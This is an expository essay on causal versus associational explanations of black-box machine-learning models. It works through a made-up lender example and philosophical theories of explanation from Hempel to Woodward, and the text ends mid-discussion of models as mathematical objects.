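# Causal and associational explanations of black-box models: what each can tell a user

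## What is being explained, and the difference between association and cause

A black-box model is a machine-learning model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose way of turning one into the other they cannot follow. Lenders use such models to score loan applicants, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk. The models are often opaque because of their size. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) note in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that the function behind a decision may have an internal state of millions of interdependent values, which can be too complex for a person to comprehend. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define a black box relative to a person, so a system that its developers understand can still be a black box to the doctor who works with it.

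Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to explain these models to people. People want explanations for different reasons. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that a system's builders ask whether it works as intended, while a person subject to its decisions is more likely to ask whether the treatment was fair and what to do differently next time. The European Union's AI Act also sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from those who deploy AI in high-risk settings, as Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) note in *FADO*.

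The model is a trained function f. The prediction, Ŷ, is what f returns for a given input. The target, Y, is the real-world quantity that the developers trained f to predict. For a lender, Y is whether the borrower repays, and Ŷ is the model's estimate of the probability of repayment. Much of the trouble with explanations comes from confusing Ŷ with Y.

Most of the explanations that people receive take one of these forms:

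- A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its importance to a prediction or to the model as a whole (SHAP and LIME are two widely used tools for producing one).
- A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the model to give another output, for instance how much more income would have turned a refusal into an approval.
- A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, that someone fits to imitate the black box, either everywhere or only near one case.
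- A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction as one input varies and the other inputs keep the values they have in the data.

All of these describe f, but they are easily misread as describing borrowers or patients. As Dassen notes in *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, a user who sees the prediction change when a feature changes may conclude that changing the feature in reality would change the target. That does not follow in general, and explaining why requires some definitions.

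### Seeing, doing and imagining

Two variables are associated when learning the value of one changes the probabilities of the other. In symbols, P(Y | X) differs from P(Y), where P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases in which X holds. Association is symmetric, so if X carries information about Y, the reverse is also true. It can arise because X causes Y, because Y causes X, or because a third variable, called a confounder, causes both. Afroogh and colleagues add selection, where X and Y both influence which cases end up in the data.

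Zhao and Hastie (2019) illustrate the difference between association and cause in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. Suppose the hours a student works determine her grade, apart from some noise. A teacher who knows only the grades can run the regression backwards to estimate the hours, and the estimates may be useful. But an extra hour of work raises the grade, whereas a few extra points from the teacher don't change the hours worked. Both equations can be used for prediction, but only the one from hours to grade can be used to predict the effect of a change.

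An intervention, written do(X = x) in Judea Pearl's notation, sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. One way to compute the result is to use a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and of background factors. Weaker causal assumptions are sometimes enough, as the lender's example below shows. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, writes a structural causal model as a tuple ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. U stands for the background factors, V for the variables whose values the equations determine, F for the equations, and P(U) for a probability distribution over the background factors.

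The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, whose equations (simplified a little) are:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

If the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and the meat is in place, the meat comes out well done. Someone who sees a low flame on a working grill can infer that the knob is on low. Forcing the flame to low, by contrast, means replacing the second equation with "Flame = low" and leaving the others unchanged. The meat then comes out rare, but the knob is still on high. An intervention changes only the variable and what lies downstream of it, so P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) can differ.

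A counterfactual goes a step further. It concerns a case whose outcome is already known, and asks what the outcome would have been had some variable taken another value. Karimi describes the standard computation: infer the background factors from what actually happened, change the variable in question, then run the equations forward with those same background factors. (The word has an unfortunate double use. A counterfactual explanation, in the list above, concerns only what f would return for another input. A counterfactual in a causal model can concern anything in the model, including whether a borrower would have repaid.)

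Pearl's hierarchy runs from association to intervention to counterfactual, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. According to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. More observational data therefore cannot answer a question about interventions unless someone adds causal assumptions.

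### The premium card

A made-up lender shows all of this in numbers. Half of its borrowers have secure jobs. Of the borrowers with secure jobs, 80% hold a premium credit card, and of the rest 20% do. Borrowers with secure jobs repay 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time, whether or not they hold the card. For 1,000 borrowers that gives these counts:

| | Hold the card | Of these, repay | No card | Of these, repay |
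|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| No secure job | 100 | 50 | 400 | 200 |
| All | 500 | 410 (82%) | 500 | 290 (58%) |

Card holders repay 82% of the time and the others 58%, a gap of 24 points. If the lender sent every borrower a card, the 500 with secure jobs would still repay at 90% and the other 500 at 50%, so 700 of the 1,000 would repay. The same number would repay if the lender canceled every card, so the card has no effect on repayment. Job security is a confounder because it makes people more likely both to hold the card and to repay.

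The two calculations differ only in their weights. To get the rate among holders, one averages over the jobs that holders have:

P(repay | card) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82

To get the rate after an intervention, one averages over the jobs that everyone has, since handing out cards does not change who has which job:

P(repay | do(card)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

Zhao and Hastie give the general version of this second sum, Pearl's back-door adjustment. It is valid when the variables averaged over block every path by which common causes could link X to Y, and none of them is an effect of X.

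The table does not establish that condition. Another lender could have exactly the same counts but offer a card that includes membership of a recruitment service, which is why so many holders have secure jobs. At that lender, the card causes secure employment, which causes repayment, so giving everyone a card would raise repayment to 82%, and withdrawing all the cards would lower it to 58%. The same 1,000 records are consistent with an effect of 24 points and an effect of zero, and telling which is right requires knowing how people get their cards and jobs.

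Counterfactual questions require even more information. Suppose a borrower at the original lender had no secure job and defaulted. Would she have repaid with a secure job? Suppose each borrower has a luck score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and repays if the score is below 90 with a secure job or below 50 without one. Her default shows that her score is at least 50. Of the 50 points between 50 and 100, 40 lie below 90, so the probability that she would have repaid is 80%. If instead a borrower's luck in a secure job is independent of her luck outside one, her default gives no information about how she would have done, and the probability is 90%. Both sets of equations yield the same table and the same result for every experiment the lender could run on cards or jobs.

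### What the model makes of the card

If the lender trains a model on these records with the card as its only input, its best predictions are 82% for holders and 58% for everyone else. Changing the input from "no card" to "card" then raises the prediction by 24 points.

For this model, the card's association with the target is 24 points, its causal effect on the prediction is 24 points, and its causal effect on repayment is zero. It is accurate to tell an applicant that not having a card lowered her score by 24 points. Getting a card would raise her score but would not make her more likely to repay. If the lender took the explanation as advice and sent everyone a card, the model would predict an 82% repayment rate, but the actual rate would be 70%.

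The lender now trains another model, with both the card and the job as inputs. Among people with the same kind of job, the card carries no further information about repayment, so an accurate model ignores it and predicts 90% for secure jobs and 50% for the rest. Changing the card entry therefore doesn't change the prediction. Card holders still receive higher predictions on average, 82% against 58%, because more of them have secure jobs. So even in the model column, the card can have a 24-point association with the prediction and no effect on it.

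| | Card and the model's prediction | Card and repayment in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Holders receive higher predictions: 24 points, with either model | Holders repay more often: 24 points |
| Cause | Changing the card entry raises the prediction: 24 points with the card-only model, 0 with the card-and-job model | Giving someone the card makes repayment likelier: 0 points |

The rows separate associational claims (top) from causal claims (bottom), and the columns separate claims about the model (left) from claims about the world (right). Afroogh and colleagues draw a similar matrix, but three of its four cells describe mistakes, such as presenting a pattern in the model as an account of the world. It seems more useful for each cell to hold a claim that may be true or false in a given case and needs its own kind of evidence.

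Some familiar measures belong in more than one cell of the grid. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one input across the records and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Shuffling intervenes on f's input, but the score compares f's output with the actual Y, so it also depends on an association in the world. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that a positive score does not show whether the feature is a cause of the target, an effect of it or neither.

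In messier cases than the card example, an association can have the opposite sign from the causal effect. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, simulates a company's subscribers, so the true effects are known, and trains a model to predict who renews. Larger discounts go with lower predicted renewal, although in the simulation a discount slightly raises the chance of renewal. This happens because the sales staff give the big discounts to customers who seem to have little need of the product, and the model has no measure of that need. Reporting more bugs goes with higher predicted renewal, though reporting a bug has no effect on renewal.

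A feature can also affect the outcome in the world but have little effect on the model's prediction. Flaxman and colleagues build a small causal system in which X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes Y. X₁ adds little to a model that has access to both, since X₂ already carries everything X₁ could contribute, so X₁ gets a low SHAP score. Someone could still change Y by changing X₁. A model may also rely on a suppressor variable, which has no association with the target but removes noise from another feature.

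### Where the disagreement lies

Some of the disagreement over causal and associational explanations is about labels. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the change in a prediction when one input moves from its current value to a baseline "inherently association". *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026) likewise holds that SHAP and partial dependence plots capture associations rather than causal relationships. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) makes nearly the opposite objection, that SHAP alters inputs and so treats the model as if it could be used to answer questions above the level of association. It proposes to explain models from observed cases alone.

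Both complaints can be right, because they concern different columns. Changing an input and recording the output is an experiment on f, so the result is a causal fact about f. It shows at most an association between the input and the target, which f picked up in training. Cheng and colleagues are asking about the target, because they want to know when the change in prediction shows that a feature is a direct cause of the outcome. In the card-only model, the same 24 points are an effect on Ŷ but only an association with Y.

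Other disagreements remain after the relabelling. One, between the top-left and bottom-left cells, is about whether an account of a model should report how predictions vary across the inputs that actually occur or how they respond when someone alters an input. *Rule of Thumb* prefers observed inputs because altered ones may resemble nothing in the training data, and the model's output there can be arbitrary. If no borrower without a secure job had ever held the card, the card-and-job model's answer for someone with the card but no secure job would be a guess, and an explanation that relied on it would be explaining a guess. By contrast, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, criticise feature-importance measures as "purely associational" and ask for the features that make a difference to Ŷ. They draw on interventionism,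 James Woodward's theory that X explains Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

But their features need not be the model's inputs. For a system that classifies chest X-rays, they look at features such as fluid in the lung, although the inputs are pixels. The equivalent question for the lender is whether a secure job raises the card-only model's prediction. The job is not an input, so there is no entry to change. But people with secure jobs hold the card more often, and their average prediction is about 77%, against 63% for the rest. If secure jobs lead people to take out the card, giving someone a secure job would raise her expected score by 14 points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines a causal feature effect as the change in the prediction under an external intervention on a feature. The size of that effect depends greatly on whether the intervention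 means editing the record or changing the person.

Researchers disagree most about the right-hand column, and whether an explanation of a model should also tell its user about the world. Two queries to the card-only model show how the card affects the prediction, without any theory of credit or employment, but no number of queries would show how the card affects repayment. Karimi nevertheless argues that a true causal model of the system that generates the data is both necessary and sufficient for answering XAI's central questions. Afroogh and colleagues hold that XAI by default explains the model and not the world, but they doubt that it can be limited to the model, because words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" lead people who rely on these tools in hospitals and firms to infer causes in the world.

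## What philosophical theories of explanation require

Critics who complain that feature-importance scores are "purely associational" assume that associations don't explain. Philosophers of science took several decades to reach that view. Carl Hempel, whose 1940s theory set the terms of the modern debate, tried to define explanation without referring to causes. His successors spent much of their effort on a few counterexamples to his definition.

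Philosophical theories of explanation concern why something happened or why a pattern holds. They are not meant to cover explanations of what a word means or how to bake a pie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out. They also assume that a true, well-supported description may still explain nothing. For example, a bird guide may describe a species accurately without explaining how it came to look that way.

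### Deducing an outcome from a law

In 1948 Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain something is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature, and the deduction must fail without that law. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model. The law "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" can help to explain why a particular sample of gas expanded. "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" is at best accidentally true, and it doesn't explain why any member is bald. Hempel never found a satisfactory test for telling laws from accidental truths, and no later proposal has won general acceptance.

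On Hempel's account, an explanation helps because anyone who knew the circumstances and the laws could have expected the event. *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* therefore includes a section on explanation as potentially predictive. Hempel thought causal claims needed to be analyzed in terms of regularities. If he was right, predicting and explaining differ little, and a sufficiently accurate model of borrowers would explain who repays, provided its rules were laws.

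The flagpole example shows what is wrong with Hempel's account. When the sun is about 27 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of about 20 metres. The length of the shadow follows from the height of the pole, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines. The height of the pole also follows from the length of the shadow, the same angle and the same law. Both deductions meet Hempel's conditions, but only the first is an explanation. The shadow's length doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall, since the pole has that height because somebody built it that way.

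The barometer example raises a different problem. If storms always followed a falling barometer, one could deduce the storm from the reading. But because falling air pressure causes both, the reading only predicts the storm and doesn't explain it, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes.

Wesley Salmon added a case in which an irrelevant fact makes the outcome certain. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he will not become pregnant. The argument is sound and the generalisation has no exceptions, but the pills are not the reason he does not become pregnant. Salmon concluded that an explanation, unlike an argument, fails if it includes an irrelevant fact.

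Hempel's conditions may also be too strict. Michael Scriven pointed out that "the impact of my knee on the desk" explains why an inkwell tipped over, although the speaker cites no law. Hempel replied that such a claim tacitly asserts a law linking knocks to spills. Philosophers still disagree about whether that reply works, but it doesn't address the flagpole and pill examples, where there is a law but no explanation.

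### From high probability to relevance

Most generalisations about people have exceptions. Hempel allowed for this by recognising two statistical types of explanation besides the deductive-nomological type. A deductive-statistical explanation derives a narrow statistical regularity from a broader one, while an inductive-statistical explanation accounts for a single event. For example, if most people with a strep infection recover after taking penicillin, and Jones had the infection and took penicillin, then the statistic explains his recovery. An inductive-statistical explanation is good to the extent that it makes the outcome highly probable.

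The lender from the previous section shows two difficulties. A borrower with a secure job has a 90% chance of repaying, so if she repays, her job explains it. If she defaults, her job can't explain that, since it gave default only a 10% chance. Meanwhile 82% of card holders repay. If that figure counts as a statistical law, holding the card explains repayment at a lender where the card has no effect. (Hempel's full account also requires explainers to use everything relevant that they know, but this is no help to a lender without a record of people's jobs.)

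Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, calls it untenable to restrict explanation to deduction and give up on explaining chancy events, because physics strongly indicates that the universe is not deterministic. His 1971 statistical relevance model replaces the requirement of high probability with a requirement of a difference in probability. A factor C is relevant to an outcome B when the two are associated among the members of a class A.

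A relevant factor can turn out to be redundant once another one is taken into account. C screens off D from B when

P(B | A, C and D) = P(B | A and C)

while D does make a difference to B if one ignores C. Being male screens off the pills, since the probability of pregnancy is zero for men who take them and for men who don't. Falling air pressure likewise screens off the barometer.

On Salmon's model, a full explanation gives the overall probability of the outcome, divides the cases into groups within which no further factor changes the probability of the outcome, and gives the probability for each group and the group this case belongs to. In the lender example, 70% of all borrowers repay, compared with 90% of those with secure jobs and 50% of the rest. This borrower has a secure job. The explanation leaves out the card because borrowers with the same kind of job repay equally often with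 or without it.

Salmon accepted that the same facts explain why one borrower with a secure job repaid and why another defaulted, odd as that sounds. If a process is truly indeterministic, no further fact explains why one outcome occurred rather than the other, and people understand the unlikely outcome as well as the likely one. It's doubtful that repaying a loan is such a process, because someone could nearly always divide the borrowers further, by savings or health for example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about economics and sociology in general.

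Salmon's model is the closest thing in philosophy to a theory of associational explanation, since it uses only probabilities that one could estimate from records. It fails on the two made-up lenders with identical records. The job screens off the card at both, so the model leaves the card out of both explanations, although the card raises repayment at the lender that bundles it with a recruitment service. In general, a common cause of two effects implies the same relevance relations as a chain in which one variable causes the next. The flagpole also remains a problem, because the shadow is as relevant to the height as the height is to the shadow.

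By 1984 Salmon had given up on purely statistical accounts and held that explaining an event means tracing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. Christopher Hitchcock objected that a moving billiard ball carries a chalk mark along with its momentum, and tracing the process doesn't reveal which of them matters to the collision. Similarly, tracing how birth control pills dissolve in Mr Jones's bloodstream doesn't reveal that they are irrelevant to his not becoming pregnant. Salmon conceded the point in 1997 and suggested combining physical processes with statistical relevance, but he did not develop the idea in detail.

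### Woodward's interventions

James Woodward's answer, in his book of 2003, is that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. Four conditions make something, call it I, an intervention on X with respect to Y:

- I causes X.
- I overrides X's other causes, so that X depends only on I.
- I affects Y, if at all, only by way of X.
- I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route that bypasses X.

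Suppose the lender holds a lottery and gives the card only to the winners. The lottery then determines who has the card, regardless of their jobs, and winning is unrelated to jobs. Giving the card to the lender's most reliable customers instead would break the last condition. If the letter that comes with the card also reminds people to pay on time, the lottery also affects repayment through the letter, which might account for a rise in repayment.

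According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, explaining why a variable E has its value requires a true causal generalisation linking another variable C to E, and the actual value of C, from which the value of E follows. This much resembles Hempel's account, but the generalisation must also give the value E would have taken had C been different, and so answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. For example, Coulomb's law gives the strength of the electric field around a charged wire from the wire's shape and the charge along it. It also gives the field there would have been if someone had twisted the wire into a loop. The wire's color doesn't belong in the explanation, because repainting the wire wouldn't change the field.

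This deals with the counterexamples. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole's length. Pushing down the barometer's needle doesn't cause a storm, and Jones won't become pregnant if he stops taking birth control pills. The lottery for cards would also distinguish the two lenders, because winners would repay more often only at the lender with the recruitment service.

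Woodward doesn't require explanations to cite laws, and a generalisation that holds only over a limited range can explain. Hooke's law, for example, makes the force on a spring proportional to its stretch, but only until the spring is stretched too far. Within that range the law correctly predicts the results of interventions, so Woodward calls it invariant under those interventions. Generalisations that are invariant over a wider range answer more questions and give deeper explanations. A rule about borrowers could explain in the same limited way. But at the original lender, the rule that card holders repay more often doesn't hold under any intervention on the card.

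Woodward defines causes by interventions and interventions partly by causes, so he doesn't reduce causation to anything more basic. Hempel would not have accepted this drawback. Some philosophers also want to know what makes a claim about an untried intervention true. Woodward replies that ordinary science supplies the grounds, as when gravitational theory explains why a bottle would fall if someone dropped it. The circularity seems fairly harmless for explaining models, because someone who already knows that a lottery is unrelated to jobs can use that knowledge to find out about cards.

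### The argument against associations

Sani and colleagues draw on this history when they object that associational measures are symmetric, may include irrelevant information and don't support reasoning about interventions. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. If A explains B, then B does not explain A.
2. An explanation leaves out factors that make no difference to the outcome.
3. An explanation supports claims about how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different.
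4. An association by itself has no direction, does not exclude irrelevant factors and does not support claims about change.
5. So an association by itself does not explain.

Bas van Fraassen used a story about a tower to challenge the idea that explanation has a fixed direction. The builder chose the tower's height to cast a shadow of a certain length, so in that context the shadow seems to explain the height. Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's wish for such a shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. That reply seems right because the wish came before the tower, so the explanation still runs from cause to effect.

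Association has no direction when only two variables are considered. Its size can depend on which variable defines the groups being compared. For example, card holders are 24 percentage points more likely to repay than people without it, while people who repay are about 29 points more likely to hold the card than people who default. But this difference in size doesn't show which way any influence runs.

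A pattern among several variables can reveal more than a single association can. Suppose a lender mailed an offer of the card to half of its borrowers, chosen by lottery, and 60% of those people now hold the card, against 40% of the others. If jobs lead to cards, as at the original lender, the two halves will have secure jobs equally often. If cards lead to jobs, 56% of the people who got the offer will have secure jobs, against 44% of the rest. *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, by Elliott and Lange, responds to an article in which Woodward himself argues that statistical independence relations not only help people discover the direction of causation but are what that direction consists in. Even without that stronger claim, the premise holds only for single associations. Inferring a direction from a pattern also takes assumptions, for instance that an observed independence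 does not come from two effects that happen to cancel out.

**Irrelevance.** Hardly anyone denies that explanations should leave out irrelevant factors, but the claim that associations can't do this is doubtful. Salmon's condition correctly excludes the pills, the barometer and the original lender's card. However, it keeps an irrelevant factor when nobody has recorded the variable that would screen it off, so a lender with no data on jobs has to keep the card. It can also wrongly exclude a cause when the variable that screens it off is a step between that cause and its effect, as at the lender with the recruitment service.

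Associations support some claims about what would have been different. For example, if the next applicant had been a card holder, the lender should have expected an 82% chance of repayment. But that claim is about a different applicant, who would probably have had a different job too. It doesn't predict what would happen if the lender gave the actual applicant a card.

The argument should therefore conclude only that a single association, without any causal assumptions, doesn't explain why an outcome occurred. If the lender knew that a lottery had decided who held the card, the same kind of gap would estimate the card's effect and could explain some of the repayments. The lender would need to know about the lottery because the statistics could look exactly the same without one.

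### Unification, mathematics and context

Kitcher holds that scientists explain by deriving as many phenomena as they can from as few patterns of argument as possible, and that causal beliefs are a by-product of that effort. He tries to show in this way why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse. He argues that people already explain the sizes of things by how they originated and what happened to them later. Adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would explain nothing new, and replacing the old pattern with it would leave no way to explain the size of an object that has no suitable shadow.

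If Kitcher is right, a compact summary of a model might explain it without mentioning causes. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. The card-and-job model then approves everyone with a secure job. The three-word rule "approve card holders" reproduces 800 of its 1,000 decisions, yet changing the card entry on an application would change none of them. Kitcher could answer that "approve people with secure jobs" is about as short and reproduces all 1,000, and that a derivation with 200 exceptions is a poor one. This answer favors the job rule over the card rule, but it works only if the explainer considers the job as a variable.

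Eric Barnes found a case where this kind of defence fails. With Newton's laws, one can derive the planets' future positions from their present motion, or their present motion from their future positions. The two patterns of derivation unify equally well, but people ordinarily treat only the first as an explanation. Kitcher wants to account for ordinary causal judgments, so he doesn't respond that fundamental physics has no direction of explanation.

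Other philosophers object that many scientific explanations aren't causal at all. Marc Lange's example is that nobody can divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children, because 23 is not divisible by three. Leonhard Euler showed that whether a walker can cross each of Königsberg's bridges exactly once depends on how the bridges connect. Alexander Reutlinger and others point to renormalisation, a technique in physics that explains why magnets and fluids behave alike near their critical points by showing that their microscopic differences don't matter.

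Michael Strevens replies that the mathematics in the Königsberg case represents facts about causal structure. This is less plausible for the strawberry case. Woodward is willing to leave such cases outside his theory. He notes that one can change the layout of the bridges, but the link between the layout and the possible walks is mathematical. In other cases, nobody can intervene on the explaining factor. For example, stable planetary orbits are possible in three dimensions but not in more, and nobody can change the number of dimensions.

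These examples count against the claim that all explanation is causal, but they give much less support to the view that associations explain, which needs a different argument. We know from arithmetic, not observation, that 23 strawberries cannot be shared equally among three children and that with 24 each child would get eight. Non-causal explanations of this kind still show how things might have been different, and what they show is mathematically necessary, whereas a correlation in a dataset may come from a confounder.

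Van Fraassen analyses a why-question into a fact, a set of alternatives to it, and a relation that an answer must bear to them. "Why is this conductor warped?" might mean "why this one and not that one?" or "why now and not before?", and the person asking might want a cause or a function. If the relation depends on context, perhaps it can be association. Kitcher and Salmon object that van Fraassen puts no limit on which relations are allowed. Someone could define a relation of astral influence, and the positions of the planets would then explain the time of a person's death. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules out that relation, but then what counts as an explanation depends on science rather than on people's interests.

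People's interests determine which question they ask, but not which answer is correct. A lender may want to know about one applicant or about card holders in general, but whether the card made that applicant repay doesn't depend on the lender's interests. What people find explanatory also depends on more than their interests. Tania Lombrozo found that people prefer explanations citing relationships that hold across changing circumstances, which is close to what Woodward means by invariance.

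So an associational report is a poor answer to "why did this happen?", though it is often good evidence for something else. The shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall, but it is an excellent reason to believe that it is. Likewise, holding the card gives the original lender good reason to expect repayment if the lender knows nothing else about the applicant. An association can also be the thing that needs explaining, and repeating that card holders repay more often doesn't explain why they do.

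### How writers on explainable AI took the theories over

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare the methods of XAI with this literature and conclude that most of them produce simplified approximations, which are more like scientific models, rather than explanations in the philosophers' sense. Newtonian physics, for example, is an approximation that works for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. People can rely on it because they know where it fails. Someone given a simple model of a complex one may be misled if nothing indicates where the simple model fails.

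Woodward's standard distinguishes less sharply between approximations and explanations. Hooke's law is an approximation that holds only within a limited range, and it explains within that range. A simplified model of f can also explain if it correctly predicts the effects of changing f's inputs, though agreeing with f on existing cases isn't enough, as the rule about card holders showed. Mittelstadt and colleagues come close to this view when they describe simplified models as a kit practitioners can use to answer "what if" questions.

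They give another reason the range matters, using an example from Tim Miller. Someone believes that an animal with six legs and four wings is a bee. Learning that it has only three wings wouldn't change her mind, since it has probably lost one, but learning that it has two might persuade her that it's a fly. A linear approximation gives the number of wings a single weight, so it can't get both cases right.

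They also hold that XAI calls for everyday explanations, which don't appeal to scientific laws. These explanations cite at most causal relationships between the variables in a given model, and they are contrastive, meaning they explain why one thing happened and not another. For example, a refused loan applicant usually wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her.

Other accounts are more explicitly causal. In *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) requires explanations of algorithms to be causal, pragmatic and severely tested. Sani and colleagues apply Woodward's theory to the model's prediction, Ŷ, as a variable, so they explain the predictions in general rather than one person's score.

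Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, is more permissive. She imagines a company rejecting a job applicant, Nora, on an algorithm's recommendation. She lists correlational, causal and example-based explanations as ways of answering Nora, along with mathematical ones about the algorithm's design. The list is useful because Nora may have several questions. But Kasirzadeh puts the features that cause the rejection and those that merely correlate with it under the same question, and Nora would probably want to know which were which.

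The theories apply to models only if we distinguish explaining a model's output from explaining the fact it estimates. Suppose a surveyor trains a model to estimate the heights of flagpoles from the lengths of their shadows and the angle of the sun. The length of a pole's shadow explains why the model returned 10 metres, but not why the pole is 10 metres tall.

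## Whether a model's inputs cause its outputs

The surveyor's model multiplies the length of a shadow by the tangent of the sun's angle. Multiplication doesn't make anything happen, since seven times three is 21 whether or not anyone works it out. This is true even though entering a longer shadow puts a greater pole height on the screen, and so seems to cause the answer. A trained neural network is a much longer calculation, and if it is nothing more than that, it may be literally false that changing the card entry has a causal effect on the lender's prediction.

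### Running a network

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that running a network is a causal process like any other. Their example is a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. When a hospital tried it out, it agreed with the experts' category 90% of the time. They sketch how four existing theories of explanation would apply to it:

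- On Hempel's deductive-nomological model, one lists the network's weights, its architecture and the numbers that encode the image, adds the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable class, and deduces the classification.
- On his inductive-statistical model, one cites the training procedure and the training images, which make it probable that the network's classifications are accurate.
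- On Salmon's causal-mechanical model, feeding in the image and the operations of each layer are causal processes, and the signals between nodes are causal interactions.
- The "new mechanists" explain a phenomenon by the parts and activities that regularly produce it. Here the parts are nodes and layers, and the activity is signalling. The explanation can stop there and take the hardware for granted.

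One view is that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it gets. If an outcome follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred laws that jointly entail that law. Nobody may be able to understand the longer deduction, but it still explains the outcome. On this view, even the largest network already has an explanation, and people need interpretation, which means turning that explanation into one they can understand.

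Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the claim is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, since something did, and false if someone must be able to state the explanation truthfully. He argues that nobody can verify which weights produced a given output, because many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. He also argues that a list of weights isn't a law in Hempel's sense, since it only states particular facts about one artefact. In the statistical version, being told that a reliable cat detector will probably recognise a cat adds nothing to knowing that it is reliable.

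The point about weights is weak. Many settings could have fitted the data, but the developer has a file containing the ones in use. An applicant can't read that file, but this is a problem of access. The point about laws does count against using Hempel's model, although elsewhere in the chapter Páez himself compares models to laws of nature because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. Woodward's theory needs no laws, so it would avoid the problem. Erasmus and colleagues set it aside because they think it requires explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, which they regard as a separate matter from whether something is an explanation.

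Páez has a more serious objection to the causal and mechanistic versions. He calls causal talk about a network "purely analogical" because its nodes pass each other numbers, which are not physical marks like a dent or a pulse of sound.

### Models as mathematical objects

Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, agrees that causal talk isn't strictly true of a model, but he thinks the explanations can work without it. He treats models as abstract for two reasons. Training searches for a function that fits pairs of inputs and outcomes, and people who want a model explained want to know how that function behaves, rather than how a computer physically evaluates it.

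Buijsman's other reason is that models are software. The same program can run on many machines, and a particular run can fail to do what the program specifies. If a faulty chip returns 85% for a card holder, the chip has malfunctioned, and the card-only model still gives 82%. He concludes that a program is an abstract specification, linked to the machines that run it but distinct from all of them, and that causation takes place in the machines.

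He still keeps Woodward's what-if questions. An explanation can show how the output depends on the input, or how the function depends on its training data. For example, some facial recognition systems were trained mostly on lighter-skinned faces and were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Developers reduced the gap by making the data more representative.

Mathematics may not leave room for counterfactual questions. Since 2 + 2 = 4 is necessarily true, it is hard to say what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5. Buijsman borrows a proposal from the philosophy of mathematics that such conditionals are about impossible worlds, ranked by how similar they are to the actual one.

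Halpern (2025), in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, also needs impossible worlds. He considers questions such as why f(2) = 0 for the polynomial f(x) = x² − 5x + 6. One could answer that 4 − 10 + 6 = 0 or, more helpfully, that f(x) = (x − 2)(x − 3). On his theory, an explanation must be something the person didn't already know. But mathematical facts hold in every causal model, so the person would count as knowing them all. Halpern therefore lets the person consider models in which x − 2 is not a factor of f. He sees no real conceptual difference between explaining f(2) = 0 this way and explaining a child's poor school results by a year of remote learning.

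A refused applicant rarely needs to consider impossible worlds. If f(x) = x + 2, then f(2) must be 4, but the input didn't have to be 2. An input of 3 would have given 5 without any change to arithmetic. Similarly, the card-only model had to give 58% for "no card", but the application could have said "card". Changing a weight doesn't require an impossible world either, because it replaces one function with another. Impossible worlds are needed only when someone asks, as Halpern does, why a particular function has the value it does at a particular input.

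### Interventions and direction

To show that what-if questions about a model are in order, Buijsman goes through Woodward's four conditions on an intervention and asks whether each still makes sense without the word "cause". Applied to someone who edits the card entry on an application, they become:

1. The edit sets the entry.
2. The entry then depends only on the edit, and no longer on whether the applicant holds a card.
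3. The edit affects the output only by way of the function that the model applies to the entry.
4. The edit is unrelated to anything else on which the output depends. This fails if the editor also changes the job entry to make the application look more typical.

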